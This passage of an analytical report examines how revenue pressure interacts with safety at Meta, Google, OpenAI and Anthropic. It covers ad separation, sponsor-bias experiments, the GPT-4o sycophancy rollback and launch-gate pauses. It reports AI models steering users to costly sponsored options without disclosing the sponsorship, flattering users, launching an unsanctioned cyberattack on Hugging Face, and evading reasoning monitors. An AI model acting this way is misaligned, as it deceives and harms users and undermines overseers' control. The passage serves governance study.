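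The benefit of Taiwan's rule was smaller worldwide because many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When the rule blocked an ad in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue moved to the other countries, and "this would go for harm as well". Reuters gave no figure for the share of scam ads that moved. A national law can make the company protect that country's users without strengthening its safety team elsewhere.

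Meta's response to scam ads in Japan shows how a company can satisfy a regulator more cheaply than by verifying advertisers. Japanese officials were searching Meta's public Ad Library, a database of the ads on its platforms, to see how well it was dealing with scams. Meta's staff worked out which words people used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone pointed out that the ads were in fact removed, and denied that removing them was misleading. But the search results then made the platform look cleaner than it was, and Japan did not require verification. Meta later used the method in other countries.

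Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. That seems right, given the 29% figure. He also said 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from verified advertisers, up from 55% in 2024. So the company has tightened its policy to some extent without a universal law.

### The court cases of 2026

Courts have since ordered Meta to pay far more than $1 billion, though mainly over children's safety and deception rather than scam ads. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. On August 6 the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment, after finding that its platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance.

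The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. The evidence included Meta's own research. Witnesses testified that a 2018 internal report had described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". In a June 2019 test, staff found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to accounts it classed as "groomers". A June 2023 presentation stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". The court's findings of fact establish that people inside Meta had identified these problems. They don't identify an executive who rejected a particular team's proposal, so they only indirectly support the claim that revenue overruled safety.

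The judge also ordered changes to the product, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The order applied only in New Mexico and set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal, according to Education Week (2026). Within weeks, on August 26, Meta reached a larger settlement with 47 states, ending a trial in California (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion, plus more than $1 billion in a separate settlement with Texas. Teenagers will generally have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

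These limits directly reduce time spent, the kind of metric that had weighed against safety proposals in launch reviews. A growth team can't veto them because they are legally binding. When Meta (2026) announced the agreement, it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in that, but it also has a point, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can keep scrolling elsewhere.

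Another New Mexico jury found in September that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The penalty, announced on October 21, was $25 billion (Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)). Penalties are therefore not always small compared with income, since this one is about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* gives as $201 billion.

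On scam ads, though, Meta has had more success in court. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook, ruling that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In another case, where Facebook users who lost money to fake ads are suing over Meta's terms of service, Meta told the appeals court in September that the terms don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Liability for victims' losses would affect Meta's incentives much more than occasional fines. Meta's staff estimated that liability rules in Europe and Britain alone could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than the $7 billion a year it was earning worldwide from the scam ads it considered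 riskiest.

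## Separate systems for advertising and for answers

An online company can run its advertising and its main product on separate computer systems, so that the software choosing what users see has no information about who is paying. In Google's search engine, one system ranks web pages to produce what Google calls organic results, and another runs the auctions for the ads around them. OpenAI promises a similar separation in ChatGPT. Software has one advantage over a newspaper editor, since it can't favor an advertiser it has no data about. But people still set the goals for both systems, and in early 2019 Google's advertising executives asked its search executives to help them meet a revenue forecast.

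### Google's code yellow

The emails about that request became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2023), an exchange among the search team's managers, begins on February 1, 2019, when finance staff wanted them to raise a target for daily users in the United States and Germany to match the assumptions behind other departments' quotas. Shashi Thakur told his colleagues that he had no way to tune the number of users so precisely. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads," he wrote.

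Four days later Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. In an email included in Fisher and Dischler's *CONFIDENTIAL*, he blamed slow growth in searches, late revenue launches and weakness among some advertisers. He asked the search and Chrome browser teams to put someone in charge of an urgent analysis of the shortfall in searches. The emergency would end once the numbers had matched the forecast for at least a week and the revenue launches were on track. "We also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue," he added. He told the recipients to keep the message to a small group, so the information barrier still covered ordinary engineers but not their managers.

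Nick Fox, another search manager, explained the disagreement by comparing Google to a factory whose income is price times quantity:

search revenue = number of searches × average revenue per search

The advertising team worked systematically on revenue per search, and Fox thought the team resented the search team for not doing the same with the number of searches. But a better search engine may receive fewer searches, because someone who finds the right page at once doesn't need to search again. Google still planned a company goal of raising commercial searches, such as those for products, by 2% in 2019. According to Thakur, another executive had the figure removed from the published goals for fear that a leak would raise investors' expectations.

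Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote on February 6 that his team was "getting too close to the money". He didn't object to seeking more users or even more searches, and he was willing to help investigate a loss of searches, but not a loss of revenue. That distinction is hard to maintain when the advertising side wants more searches in order to increase revenue.

The code yellow lasted seven weeks, and Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to work on it, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). When it ended, Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, praised the engineers but told Gomes that searches were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps". In a reply he drafted but never sent, Gomes wrote that most of search's headcount had gone into growth projects and that he could easily increase searches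 by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. He testified that Google would never have done this. He and Raghavan then agreed to stop using the number of searches as a metric and to measure groups of searches instead.

The pressure returned within weeks. *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2023), a set of emails from spring 2019, shows that the advertising side wanted Chrome to undo a seven-month-old change to its address bar that had reduced searches. Anil Sabharwal replied for the Chrome team that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users, and he offered other changes that would increase searches. He conceded that, in hindsight, Google would probably have held the original change until it had others to offset it. Two days later Dischler pressed him again, warning that the company might miss investors' expectations for a second quarter. Dischler mentioned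 that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". He was also proud of Google's "pure approach", and didn't want staff to hear that they were changing the product because the advertising team needed money.

During the trial, a Google spokesman said, "The organic results you see in search are not affected by our ads systems." The emails are consistent with this, since Dischler seems to have meant the suggestions in Chrome's address bar when he asked about quick "ranking tweaks". An April 2019 presentation, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*, described both a "strong separation between Ads and Search" and a joint effort by the two teams to win back commercial searches. Both could be true, because the software can be separate while the staff work together.

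Google weakened the firewall between the teams when it put search engineers to work on a revenue emergency. Gomes left his post about a year later, and by the time of the 2023 trial Raghavan ran both search and advertising. The Star gives no reason for the change. The change put both departments under the same boss, an arrangement that the 2003 settlement restricted at the banks.

### How ChatGPT selects an ad

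OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the principle of answer independence, under which ads do not influence answers and the company optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI labels each ad and shows it separately from the answer.

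When someone asks for a week of easy dinners, the model writes the recipes, and the ad system might pick an ad for a meal kit based on the topic, the person's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. At launch, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched, the most relevant ad would come first. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), by October the company was describing a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs auctions and serves the ads. An auction normally gives some weight to what advertisers will pay, so an ad with a higher bid may beat a slightly more relevant one. That would not violate answer independence, which covers only the answer.

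Information is supposed to flow only one way between the systems. The ad system can use the conversation, but advertisers should not influence the model's answers. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never see chats or personal details. Users can stop the ad system from using their past chats, and those on the free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

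OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the team that controls each system, or the person who would have the final say if the advertising staff wanted a change that the staff responsible for answers opposed. At Google, Gomes and Raghavan were of equal rank and both reported to the chief executive, so nobody below him could settle their dispute.

### Changes since the launch

| | At or soon after launch | Later in 2026 |
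|---|---|---|
| Markets | United States | UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, after an expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced in March |
| Sensitive subjects | No ads near topics such as health or politics | Some health and finance ads allowed by August |
| Selection | Relevance to the topic, past chats and past responses to ads | A language model that follows several turns and runs auctions |
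| Annualized ad revenue | Reportedly about $100 million within six weeks | $1 billion by August 31 |
| Stated principle | Ads do not influence answers | Unchanged |

OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and mid-August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). The company had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards improved. An ad for a health product is also different from an ad beside a conversation about someone's illness, so the August change doesn't necessarily reverse the February rule.

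*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) takes the $1 billion figure from OpenAI. That amount was less than 2.5% of the company's annualized revenue at the time, so OpenAI could still offend advertisers without risking much of its income. If newspapers and magazines are any guide, the temptation to please advertisers will grow with advertising's share of income, so good behavior in the first year is only weak evidence of how the company will behave in the fifth.

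Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, made a similar argument in the New York Times. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but worried that later ones would not, because advertising would give OpenAI strong financial reasons to override its own rules. A launch that follows the principles therefore does not refute her argument. She compared OpenAI's principles with Facebook's early promises to its users.

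OpenAI says publicly that answer independence "will always remain true" and that ads pay for better free and low-cost service. The second claim is plausible. In Ji and colleagues' economic model, advertising can finance useful service for people who would get none from a company that sold only subscriptions, although some paying users end up worse off. But this benefit doesn't refute Hitzig's point, because a company can start selling ads for a good reason and later come to depend on the money.

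In March OpenAI also reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These results suggest that the ads don't annoy many users, but they are less informative about bias, because users who can't tell that an answer favors an advertiser have no reason to trust it less.

### How money could still reach an answer

The most direct way for advertising to influence a chatbot's answers would be through its system prompt, the developer's instructions that users normally don't see. One added sentence could tell the model to prefer certain brands. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes an open version, in which the system adds sponsored text to the model's input inside special tags, and the model works it into the answer with any required disclaimer. A hidden version would need no new technology. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince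 You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might slant its answer to a political question toward a party that had paid the company.

Someone has to write such an instruction, so it can leave a record. If a company logs every change to its system prompts and lets a person outside the advertising department read the log, that person has a good chance of catching the instruction.

Influence through training is harder to see. Developers train models partly on signs of what users like, and these can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when GPT-4o began flattering users after an update. If a company rewards a model for long conversations or frequent return visits, the model may learn to prolong conversations, even though nobody has told it about advertisers. Each extra message is another chance to show an ad, so an assistant that repairs a spreadsheet in one message earns less than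 one that takes five. Search engines likewise earn less when people find what they want immediately.

Answer independence clearly rules out training a model to win clicks for advertisers, but it may not rule out training on return visits, because a company can sincerely regard those as evidence that its product is helpful. The principle would be stronger if OpenAI listed the signals it uses in training and said which ones its advertising staff may see or propose.

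Money can also influence which conversations a company encourages. The company might build shopping tools before homework tools, or suggest follow-up questions that lead toward a purchase. Even if every answer were honest, the product would still steer people toward subjects that advertisers pay for. Google had a similar goal when it planned to increase commercial searches by 2%, which it could do without changing how it ranked pages.

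The position of the ads is another product choice. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same ad at four points in or around the same answer, for 258 conversations, and asked people to compare the results. People tended to like placements less overall when they made the ad easier to notice, and when the ad carried a label, preferences shifted toward placing it at the end of the answer. A company under revenue pressure could move its ads to a more prominent place without changing the answers.

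### Experiments on models told to favor sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system prompt does mention sponsors. The researchers set up 23 models as travel assistants for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favor those airlines. When a user asked for help choosing a flight, the model had two options, a cheap one and a sponsored one at roughly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias for or against particular airlines would not distort the results.

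Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Users whose messages suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

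The instruction was only a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheap flight without disobeying it. A model that recommended the expensive flight was doing what its operator had asked, as a shop assistant might. The result is worrying mainly because people tend to treat a chatbot as an adviser.

In a second test, the user asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in most trials. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to do so 98% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus had been one of the models that recommended the expensive flight least often in the first test.

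Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β·(c₁ − c₂)/w + γ·r·c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A high α means that the model favors sponsors regardless of the sums involved, β is the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. A $700 price difference is 140% of the wealth of someone with $500 but 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

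Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and found the same pattern. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed it. The model seems to have responded mostly to the instruction itself, and the size of the commission seems to have been almost irrelevant.

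Maier's team repeated the main experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two OpenAI models. On average, the open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time, with a range of 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help from a model whose system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders. The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that mentioned a lender to warn against it.

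The replication's more hopeful finding is that users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, these recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. The study's title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well, at 2.4% and 6.5% respectively. Most people asking about a mattress or a lawyer want a good one rather than the cheapest, and they have no equally simple rule to give the model.

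Developers can also give instructions in the user's favor, with mixed results. In Maier's test, telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests reduced its rate from 45% to 26%. In Wu's test, similar instructions often raised GPT-5.1's rate above 90%, the opposite of the intended effect. A company that plans to tell its model about sponsors can't assume that an instruction to put users first will cancel the effect.

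In all of these experiments, the researchers had instructed the models to favor sponsors. None tested ChatGPT as OpenAI runs it, so they provide no evidence that its live answers favor advertisers. They do show that a company could break the separation by adding one polite sentence to a system prompt, without retraining its model or recruiting dozens of engineers. Who has the right to edit that prompt therefore matters at least as much as how the ad system is designed.

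### What an outside audit could find

Researchers can test OpenAI's promise on the live product by asking the same questions with and without an advertiser present. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) has already examined on a large scale who sees the ads. An audit of independence would examine the answers instead.

The easiest audit compares free accounts that show ads with free accounts that have opted out of them. It can detect a system that changes answers only for people who see ads. But if OpenAI favored its advertisers in everyone's answers, both sets of accounts would show the same bias and the audit would not detect it.

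A better design needs advertisers' help. Suppose 50 companies agree to switch their ChatGPT campaigns on and off in randomly chosen weeks. The auditors write ordinary questions for each company's market, such as which mattress suits a side sleeper with $800 to spend. They ask the same questions in weeks with and without ads, delete the ads from the saved answers, and count how often the answers recommend the company. The schedule is random because companies normally advertise when they have something new to sell, which might earn them more recommendations anyway.

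The number of answers required depends on how small a bias the auditors want to detect. If p₁ is the rate of recommendations without ads and p₂ the rate with ads, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 20% to 23%, this is

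n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

or about 59 answers per company in each condition. A blatant bias is much easier to find. If ads raised the rate from 20% to 50%, about 36 answers per group would be enough. A rise of one point, from 20% to 21%, would take more than 25,000, even though one point could redirect a great many purchases in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Auditors would learn less from asking one question about mattresses 59 times than from asking 59 different questions, and answers collected in the same week may resemble each other because OpenAI has just updated the model. Careful auditors would therefore spread their questions over many weeks and collect more answers than the minimum.

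Scoring the answers could cause more problems than collecting them. When Maier's team had three AI models judge the same flight recommendations, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. In Ai and colleagues' study, even the most consistent AI judges reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Such errors can hide a real bias. If a judge catches 80% of true recommendations and wrongly reports one in 10% of the other answers, a rise from 20% to 23% looks like a rise from 24% to 26.1%, and the audit needs about 6,700 answers per group instead of 2,940. A simple rule, such as whether the answer names the company first, would be cruder but more consistent. The scorer should not know which answers came from weeks with ads.

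The auditors' accounts must also look like ordinary ones, because an AI company that recognized an auditor could take special care with its answers, as Meta did with Japanese officials' searches for scam ads. New accounts with no history would be easy to spot. Auditors who used them would also miss any bias that depends on what ChatGPT remembers about a person, so volunteers' real accounts would be better if the volunteers could protect their privacy.

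Even a perfect audit of this design would miss influence that doesn't depend on a particular campaign. If training on return visits has made a model prolong conversations, it will do so in every week of the experiment. The same is true if the model has learned to recommend a new mattress when a $40 topper would do, because that favors the whole industry and not one company. Comparing model versions from before and after advertising began might reveal such changes, but those versions also differ in many other ways. The audit would also miss a decision to build shopping tools first, since it examines only answers to questions the auditors chose.

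Finding those influences requires internal company records that show which signals went into training, which metrics decided a launch, and who asked for each change. Gomes's worry about getting too close to the money became known only because a court case made his emails public, four years after he wrote them. Outsiders could not have learned from any sample of Google's search results, however large, that the search team was working on a revenue emergency.

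## Authority to stop or delay an AI release

A launch gate lets someone inside an AI company hold a model back before release, whereas outsiders can audit the model's answers only afterward. Large AI companies describe their gates in safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Who makes the final decision matters a great deal, because a decision-maker who is also responsible for the company's growth can overrule even completely independent testers.

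### Who tests, who advises and who decides

OpenAI staff first test how well a new model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the improvement of AI itself. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders who judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. This group can only make recommendations under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model and which remaining risks to accept. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

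The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even inside the lab. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

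These rules apply to only a few kinds of harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mostly on monitoring models after release.

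Anthropic's current policy relies more on published reasoning than on fixed stopping points. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes risk reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and it aims to have outside experts review them. It also sets public safety goals that "are not hard commitments". A critical review could embarrass the company but would not by itself block a release. Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied capability thresholds to mandatory safeguards. Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

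### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, ChatGPT's managers closely watched how many people returned each day or week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct what happened next.

Engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used by default. They made many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared some users' reactions to those in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

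HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI began releasing HH anyway on April 24.

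Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's post-mortem of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that several training changes had looked beneficial separately but together probably made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh good results on its other tests against the "subjective flags" of some expert testers. It launched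 because the trial users liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The newspaper and OpenAI agree that favorable user data outweighed a warning from staff, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. The newspaper's version is worse for OpenAI because it suggests that managers could have known what was wrong before the launch.

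OpenAI also didn't mention daily return visits, saying only that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns" among other things. Neither account is neutral, because some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous and OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the failure as a gap in its tests. Neither account names the person who approved the launch or describes anyone arguing for it on revenue grounds. The pressure seems to have come through the choice of success metric, since a rise in return visits had come to count as evidence that an update was good.

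The rollback was also only a partial fix. OpenAI removed the worst version within days but restored one with a milder form of the same problem. It described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

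### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised that behavioral problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, could block a launch. "Proxy measurements or qualitative signals" would be enough, even when A/B tests looked good. This would allow a vibe check to block a launch, which it could not do in April.

OpenAI has carried out at least part of this. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. By September 2026 OpenAI also had a "blocking alignment evaluation" that some models had to pass before staff could use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). That check seems aimed more at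 models that exceed their authority than at models that flatter people.

The harder part of the promise is holding back a popular model because experienced staff dislike how it behaves. Seven months after the rollback, Hill and Valentino-DeVries described no such case, but they reported pressure to increase use. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also begun letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

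None of this breaks the promise, and letting adults choose a warmer tone is defensible. If OpenAI quietly held back an update, the public would probably never hear about it, so the promise is untested as far as outsiders can tell.

### The Astra pause

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. The company then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let the runs resume one at a time as it made them more secure.

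On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

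| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Kept it on hold until August 28 |
| Astra training and tests that fell short of the new security rules | Paused them until they complied |
| Astra training and tests that met the rules | Continued them |
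| Safety and alignment research | Moved it to the secure systems first |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still had them on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). On September 1, the company classed Astra as Critical, the first model to get that label, and in the same announcement judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

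OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organizations received it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The pause was narrower than the framework's instruction to halt further development. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It would therefore be a fairly weak defense to say that in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that its safeguards were ready by the time it was sure. OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*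 (2026). A sensible rule would exempt some work, since a complete halt would have stopped safety tests too, but OpenAI should have written the exemptions before it needed them.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. The company relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But Astra also seemed much less inclined to misbehave. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Releasing Astra may well have been right, but the decision depended on how executives chose to weigh these results.

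### What the delay cost and who ordered it

OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. A spokesperson said only that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks".

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion in August, or $770 million a week. If Astra would have raised that by 5%, a number invented for illustration, a four-week delay cost about $150 million, though some of that income may have been delayed rather than lost. That is small beside the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to burn during the year.

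The limits on access may have cost more. Companies use such models to find holes in their own software, and Forlini reports that OpenAI is counting on this market for much-needed income and has made it a top priority for its new revenue chief. OpenAI still gave only a small group of testers, including the US government, access to Astra's full hacking abilities. The restriction didn't entirely conflict with the sales plan, though, since the defenders who get access first are also likely customers.

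OpenAI's announcements don't identify who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the company didn't mention any recommendation from the group. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety staff persuaded reluctant executives or the executives already wanted to stop. Without knowing that, they can't treat the pause as good evidence that the launch gate works, because it may mostly reflect what the chief executive wanted.

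OpenAI also had outside reasons for caution. Members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after the Hugging Face attack, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The White House was working on a process to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI voluntarily told officials about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

The gate produced a decision that almost certainly reduced revenue, but whether the firewall held also depends on the rewritten framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a stronger gate than the old one because it would apply well before launch. But OpenAI described the most rigorous form of this documentation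 as an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and Mythos

Anthropic had weakened its own stopping rule six months earlier, in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

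Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND called "currently not possible".

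Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless, and many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

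Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for a pause of years, since a company that stopped for that long could become irrelevant. But competition was always going to be the main reason the promise would be expensive to keep, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". By the test used here, the firewall eroded, because the company narrowed its promise before the promise had forced a costly pause. The Astra case shows that a company can slow down for a few weeks while its rivals carry on. Anthropic was concerned about safeguards that might take much longer, but the case suggests that a promise of shorter pauses could have survived.

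OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but under stricter conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic instead made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations, so competition can prevent those commitments from applying at all.

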